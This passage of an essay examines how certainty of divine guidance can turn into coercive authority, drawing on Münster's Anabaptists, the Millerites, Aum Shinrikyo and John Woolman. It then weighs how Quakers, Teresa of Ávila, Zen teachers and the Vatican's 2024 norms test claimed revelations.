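People who are certain that God guides them sometimes force others to obey, but not always. In 1534 a few men who believed that God spoke to them took over the German city of Münster and killed people who defied them. Two centuries later John Woolman, a New Jersey tailor who was just as sure of God's guidance, went from house to house asking slaveholders to reconsider owning slaves.

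### From certainty to authority

Suppose the woman from the retreat begins to teach. She tells her students that nobody has a lasting self, and one of them answers that he has looked and still finds one. She could gain authority over him in four steps:

1. She says that words can't convey what she saw, so he can't assess it by listening to her.
2. She concludes that he disagrees because he hasn't seen it yet.
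3. She takes his disagreement as a sign that she is right, since a mind attached to its self would be bound to resist.
4. When something she predicted doesn't happen, she finds another meaning for the prediction.

By then, nothing he could say or observe would count against her. If she tells him to sell his house, he can raise no objection that she would accept.

The first two steps are sometimes reasonable, since a beginning violinist may not hear that a note is flat. But an electronic tuner can show whether the teacher is right.

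The third step is a mistake in probability. If students' agreement makes it more likely that she is right, then disagreement must make it less likely, including that of the people who went home from the retreat unconvinced. She could treat the student's doubt as support only if she would have treated his agreement as evidence against her.

In a 1671 draft of his *Essay*, Locke wrote that once a Quaker believes his teacher is inspired, it is useless to argue against the teacher's doctrines. Anstey shows in *Locke, the Quakers and Enthusiasm* that the version printed in 1690 has "Enthusiast" instead of "Quaker", and suggests that Locke wanted to spare his Quaker friends. He had prepared the book for publication while living with one of them in Rotterdam.

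In notes he wrote in that house on the Quaker writer Robert Barclay, he also argued that a Quaker who has felt the Spirit can't know whether any other Quaker ever has, since nobody can feel another person's inner perception. Similarly, when a student tells the woman that he has now seen what she saw, she has only his word for it. If she accepts the word of students who agree with her, she needs a reason to dismiss the word of those who looked just as carefully and disagree.

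### Münster, 1534–35

The Anabaptists were Protestants who baptised adults instead of infants, and most of them refused to fight. One of their leaders, Melchior Hoffman, preached that Christ would return to Strasbourg in 1533. According to History Today's *Execution of the Tailor-King*, the authorities there jailed him, and Christ did not return. Jan Matthys, a baker from Haarlem, won over many of Hoffman's followers and threatened doubters with hell. When he heard that large crowds in Münster were listening to similar preaching, he had a new vision in which Münster, not Strasbourg, was the New Jerusalem (Christianity Today, 1999).

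His followers gained control of Münster in February 1534, while the local bishop was preparing to besiege it. On 27 February they drove out everyone who refused baptism. Bax's *Rise and Fall of the Anabaptists*, a history sympathetic to them, describes families leaving through the gates in wind and sleet, and 300 people accepting baptism that day to stay. A smith named Rüscher said on guard duty that the prophets would go on prophesying until they broke everybody's necks. Jan of Leiden, Matthys's chief disciple, stabbed him with a halberd. The prophets later visited Rüscher and told him it was God's will that he recover, but he died within a week.

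Matthys had also predicted that the world would end at Easter. That day, believing God had told him to, he attacked the besiegers with a handful of men and was killed. Jan of Leiden said that God had let Matthys die so that people would not think more of him than of God, and that God would send them a greater prophet. Jan then took over as leader.

From then on, as Bax tells it, revelations settled questions of government. Jan announced that God wanted a new constitution, and nobody dared to disagree. In July his preachers ordered every woman to marry, allowed men several wives and warned that anyone who refused would face God's anger. About 200 people rebelled a week later, and Jan's side executed more than sixty. After the defenders repelled an assault, another prophet declared that God had made Jan king of the whole earth.

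Jan once summoned the people to march out to the promised land. When about ten thousand had gathered, he told them that the hour had not come, he had only been testing their faith, and they should stay for a feast. His deputy, Bernhard Knipperdolling, then claimed a revelation of his own, sat down on the throne and said he was the rightful king. Both men claimed to speak from revelation, but only Jan had guards. He told the crowd that Knipperdolling was out of his mind and locked him up for three days, until Knipperdolling said the devil had misled him.

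In June 1535, with the city starving, a resident named Heinrich Gresbeck showed the bishop's army how to get in. The soldiers killed most of the men. The following January, the bishop's men tortured and executed Jan and two other leaders and hung their bodies from a church tower in iron cages that are still there.

Münster fits the later steps well but not the first. Matthys never claimed that his message was beyond words. He named a place and a date, and he lost support when the prediction failed. In an update to *Münster Anabaptists* (1957), an article in the online Mennonite encyclopedia GAMEO, the historian James Stayer writes that Dutch followers began to doubt the prophets after Easter. Jan's explanation seems to have worked better inside the walls. But people there had seen what happened to Rüscher, and the bishop was killing Anabaptists he captured, so we can't infer from their silence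 how many believed Jan.

The violence also had causes other than revelation. The same encyclopedia attributes much of the fanaticism to the ruthless persecution of Anabaptists in the Netherlands. Suderman (2017) argues in *Sometimes It's the Place* that the city's rulers copied the violence of a society whose authorities regularly executed Anabaptists and gave religious reasons for it. He also points out that the only first-hand account of life in the city is Gresbeck's, which is openly hostile. Gresbeck had betrayed the city, so he had good reason to make its rulers look bad. But even Bax, who defends the rulers, accepts most of the events described here.

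### The Millerites, 1844

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, worked out the date of Christ's return by arithmetic. The Book of Daniel says that a sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Miller took each day to mean a year and the cleansing to mean Christ's return, and he counted from 457 BC, when a Persian king had issued a decree about Jerusalem:

2,300 − 457 = 1843

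William Miller expected Christ to return between March 1843 and March 1844. When that year had passed, his followers pointed out that there is no year 0 between 1 BC and AD 1, so the count should end in 1844. The preacher Samuel Snow settled on 22 October, which he took to be the Jewish Day of Atonement. Tens of thousands of people waited for it. Some left their crops in the fields because they believed they would not need them.

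Nothing happened, and many gave up the belief. Miller admitted that he had been wrong about the date, but until his death in 1849 he still expected Christ to come soon. On the morning after the predicted day, Hiram Edson, another farmer, was crossing a cornfield when he suddenly became convinced that the date had been right and only the event was wrong. He believed that Christ had entered the inner room of a sanctuary in heaven that day, rather than coming to earth. The Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members, grew partly from this idea.

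Edson's insight is a clear case of the fourth step. Between 21 and 23 October, the prediction changed from something everybody would see to something nobody on earth could see, so it could no longer be proved wrong. This doesn't prove Edson wrong, but the quiet day doesn't support his new claim either, since it would have been just as quiet if there were no sanctuary in heaven.

The other steps fit less well. Miller published his reasoning from a book his readers already accepted, rather than claiming a private revelation, and anyone could check the subtraction. For a time, some Millerites held that God had shut the door of salvation on everyone who had rejected the message. But they had no army or courts to enforce their beliefs, and a farmer who thought Miller was wrong was free to harvest his potatoes as usual.

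### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. Two years later he said he had reached final enlightenment in the Himalayas, and in 1987 he named his group Aum Shinrikyo. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. More than a thousand had left their families, given the group their property and moved into its communes.

At first, followers could check some of Asahara's teachings for themselves. He taught them to expect lights and a rush of energy up the spine, and after long hours of meditation, fasting and too little sleep, many experienced both. Later the group also gave people LSD, sometimes without telling them. Many followers took these experiences as evidence that Asahara was right about other things too, including a coming world war. But the lights were not evidence about the war, because hunger, exhaustion and LSD can produce them whether or not a war is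 coming.

Asahara taught that a disciple should empty himself and become a copy of his guru. A disciple who doubted an order could therefore blame his doubt on what was left of his ego. Asahara also taught a version of *poa*, a Buddhist term for guiding a dying person's consciousness to a better rebirth. In his version, an enlightened guru could benefit people by having them killed, though nobody could check whether the victims were better off.

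In 1989 members killed a follower who wanted to leave. Later that year they killed a lawyer who was helping members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament in 1990, and when all of them lost, he said someone had tampered with the votes. In June 1994 the group released sarin, a nerve gas, in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995, with a police raid approaching, five members released it on Tokyo subway trains, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018.

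Aum went beyond the fourth step. Millerites could only wait for their prediction to come true, but Asahara's chemists could try to cause part of the catastrophe he had foretold. Locke describes a man who deceives himself before he deceives others, which may not fit Asahara. He explained very little at his trial, and nobody knows how much he believed. Most members knew nothing about the sarin. Their faith in his enlightenment helps explain why they stayed and obeyed, but the attacks also depended on secrecy.

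People remember Münster and Aum because they ended so badly. Nobody has counted the equally certain teachers whose students lost interest and left. These cases can therefore show how private certainty turns into coercion, but not how often it does.

### John Woolman and the slaveholders

Locke thought the Quakers might become dangerous too. In 1656 he attended the first day of the trial of James Nayler, a Quaker leader who had ridden into Bristol in imitation of Christ entering Jerusalem. Anstey reports that in 1667 Locke listed the Quakers among groups that would be "dangerous to the state" if they became more numerous. In 1681 the Quaker William Penn received the colony of Pennsylvania. Quakers dominated its assembly until the 1750s, and they did not expel people for rejecting the inner light.

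Many Quakers owned slaves, as William Penn had. John Woolman was a young shop assistant in New Jersey in the early 1740s when his employer told him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. He wrote it, but told his employer and the buyer that he thought slavery was inconsistent with Christianity. The next time someone asked him for such a document, he refused. He became a tailor and spent much of the next thirty years travelling to talk to slaveholders, because he believed God required it. When he stayed in their houses, he often insisted on paying the enslaved people who had served him.

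Most white people around Woolman accepted slavery, and he relied on an inner conviction at least as much as Jan of Leiden did. He differed from Jan in three ways.

He persuaded people and did not force them. A slaveholder who disliked his visit could show him the door.

Woolman also gave reasons against slavery in an essay published in 1754. He asked readers to imagine that they and their children had been enslaved for generations, and to consider how they would want others to treat them. He argued that a person's colour has no bearing on their rights, and that owning slaves makes the owner's children proud and idle. Readers who had never felt an inner light, or who thought Woolman was deluded, could still judge these arguments.

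Woolman's community also tested his calling. A Quaker who felt called to travel and preach first asked the local meeting for a certificate, and a committee approved Woolman's essay before he printed it. In 1758 the Quakers' yearly meeting in Philadelphia sent Woolman and others to visit members who owned slaves. In 1776 it decided to expel members who would not free their slaves. Expulsion was a penalty, but it took only their membership, not their houses or their lives.

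Pacifism alone does not explain why the Quakers differed from Münster's Anabaptists, who had also been peaceful until their prophets told them to take up arms in February 1534. A Quaker who announced that God now wanted war would have had to convince the meeting, whereas a prophet in Münster could cancel a rule at once by announcing a new revelation.

Woolman was right about slavery, but that doesn't show that God was guiding him. Slaveholding Quakers consulted the same inner light and felt no objection, and enslaved people needed no revelation to know that slavery was wrong. His conviction probably gave him the courage to disagree with nearly everyone he knew, but other people's reason to think he was right comes from his arguments.

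### What religious tests can detect

Religious communities have had long experience of members who claim a revelation, and some have developed ways to examine them.

Quakers decide such matters together and without voting. They sit in silence, speak when they feel moved to, and wait until the clerk can state a conclusion that the meeting accepts. Nayler's disgrace was one reason they came to rely more on the group. The method can expose an idea that is hasty or suits only its proposer, but it works badly when an error suits most of the people in the room. In 1688, four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their fellow Quakers a protest against slavery, based on the rule that we should treat others as we want to be treated. Two local meetings found it too weighty to decide and passed it upwards, and the yearly meeting declined to judge it. The Philadelphia Quakers did not ban slaveholding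 among themselves until 1776.

Teresa of Ávila gave further signs for judging whether words come from God. She held that God's words take effect at once, so that a frightened person who hears "do not be afraid" stops being afraid, and that they leave a deep peace. These signs may distinguish an overwhelming experience from a daydream, but a comforting delusion could produce both effects.

Teresa showed her best judgment with a nun who lay in a stupor for up to eight hours at a time, which others took for rapture. Teresa suspected that the nun was weak from too much fasting and penance. When the nun ate and slept properly, the stupors stopped. This was a real outside check on Teresa's suspicion, because the stupors could have continued.

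Teresa also insisted on obedience. When her confessors decided that her visions of Christ came from the devil, they told her to make a rude gesture at the vision whenever it appeared. She obeyed, though she hated doing it and thought the confessors were wrong. Her obedience showed that she could accept correction, which Matthys could not, but it didn't show who was right about the visions.

Zen teachers have a warning that is harder to abuse, because a student who follows it can't use a vision to claim authority over anyone. They call the visions, voices and strange sensations that arise in meditation *makyō*, roughly "the devil's realm", and tell students to ignore them, even a vision of the Buddha, and go back to the breath. The *Śūraṅgama Sūtra*, a Buddhist scripture popular in Zen, describes fifty such states and says many are harmless unless the meditator decides he has become a sage.

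The weak point is the teacher, who still decides which students are awakened. Haku'un Yasutani was a Japanese master whose lectures on *makyō* reached many Western readers in the 1960s. In 1943 he had published a militarist and antisemitic book. He may have learned from his training to recognise a student who was clinging to a vision, but he still shared the prejudices of wartime Japan.

### The Vatican's rules

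The Catholic Church teaches that God's public revelation ended with Christ and his apostles, and that nobody has to believe a later, private one. In practice, bishops have sometimes announced that an apparition was certainly real. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Norms for Proceeding in the Discernment of Alleged Supernatural Phenomena* (2024), issued by the Vatican office responsible for doctrine, tries to stop this. A bishop investigates with a commission that includes a theologian, a church lawyer and an expert suited to the case. He then normally proposes one of six conclusions, which the office must approve:

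| Conclusion | What it means |
|---|---|
| *Nihil obstat* | There are good signs and no serious problems. The bishop may encourage the devotion. |
| *Prae oculis habeatur* | There are good signs, but also confusion or risks that the bishop has to look into. |
| *Curatur* | There are significant problems, but the devotion has spread widely and does some good. The bishop neither bans nor encourages it. |
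| *Sub mandato* | The problem is people who exploit the event, for example for money. The bishop takes charge. |
| *Prohibetur et obstruatur* | The risks are very serious. The bishop tells Catholics not to take part. |
| *Declaratio de non supernaturalitate* | Firm evidence, such as a confession of lying, shows that the event was not supernatural. |

None of these conclusions declares that an event was supernatural, though the pope can authorise an exception. Catholics don't have to believe in the event even after the most favourable conclusion.

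One reason for the change is that positive rulings had proved unreliable. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith describes apparitions reported in the 1950s that a bishop judged not supernatural in 1956. The Vatican agreed in 1957 and again in 1974. Another bishop declared them supernatural in 2002, and in 2020 his successor returned to the original verdict. The Dicastery calls this period "seventy excruciating years". It says that no more than six cases have been officially resolved since 1950.

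Investigators can use some of the criteria to detect an error whatever they themselves believe. Experts can find out whether the blood on a crucifix is the visionary's own, and accountants could find out who keeps the pilgrims' money. The commission also has to consider mental illness and question eyewitnesses while their memories are fresh. The office considers it especially grave to use mystical experiences to control or abuse people, and this rule would apply to a Catholic who acted as Asahara did, even if his visions were real.

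Other criteria can only measure conformity. Agreement with Catholic doctrine and habitual docility towards Church authority both count in a visionary's favour. If the doctrine is true, checking messages against it does rule out some false ones. But a visionary who is honest, sane and right that her bishop is corrupt would lose credit for saying so in an inquiry run by that bishop. The commission also looks at conversions and acts of charity, which may be real benefits but don't show where the vision came from.

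### Whether the tests silence reformers

Critics can therefore object that such tests protect whatever a community already believes. *Tightening up on apparitions* (Spuntoni, 2024) describes the Vatican's new rules as a tightening of control, despite the assurance that they are not meant to control or stifle the Spirit. In 1959 the Vatican banned the writings of Faustina Kowalska, a Polish nun who had reported visions of Christ. It lifted the ban in 1978, and the pope made her a saint in 2000. The Church therefore suppressed for nineteen years the writings of a woman it now considers a saint, though this doesn't establish that her visions were genuine.

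The Quakers also silenced Benjamin Lay, a former sailor who had rightly been denouncing slavery for years before Woolman began. In 1738 he stood up in a meeting in Burlington, New Jersey, and plunged a sword into a hollowed-out book that hid a bladder of red juice, spattering the slaveholders around him. The Philadelphia Quakers disowned him. Woolman's gentler manner may have made him more persuasive, but it also made him easier to approve, even though Lay's claims about slavery were just as true.

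Defenders of the tests can rightly reply that most people who claim a revelation are mistaken, so a community has to filter the claims somehow. But even a good test can pass far more false messages than true ones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1,000 people claim a new message from God and ten of them are right. A test that stops 90% of the false messages and half of the true ones will pass 99 false messages and 5 true ones. A message that passes is still about 95% likely to be false, and the community has turned away five people who were right.

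A community that used this test to decide whom to obey would usually obey someone who was wrong, and using it to decide who may speak would silence half of the true reformers. It would do better to let all 1,000 speak without obliging anyone to believe them. It could save its strictest tests for people who want power over others, such as a teacher who asks for a student's house. The Catholic rule that nobody has to believe a private revelation fits this approach, but a ban like the one on Kowalska's writings does not, because it restricts who may speak.

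According to Boespflug and Pasnau, Locke helped end England's licensing law for printed books in 1695. This led to a flood of pamphlets, many of which he would have regarded as enthusiasm.

Lay benefited from a similar freedom in Pennsylvania. His fellow Quakers could disown him, but they couldn't stop Benjamin Franklin from printing his book against slaveholders. He lived to hear that the yearly meeting had decided in 1758 to act against members who bought and sold slaves, and reportedly said he could now die in peace.
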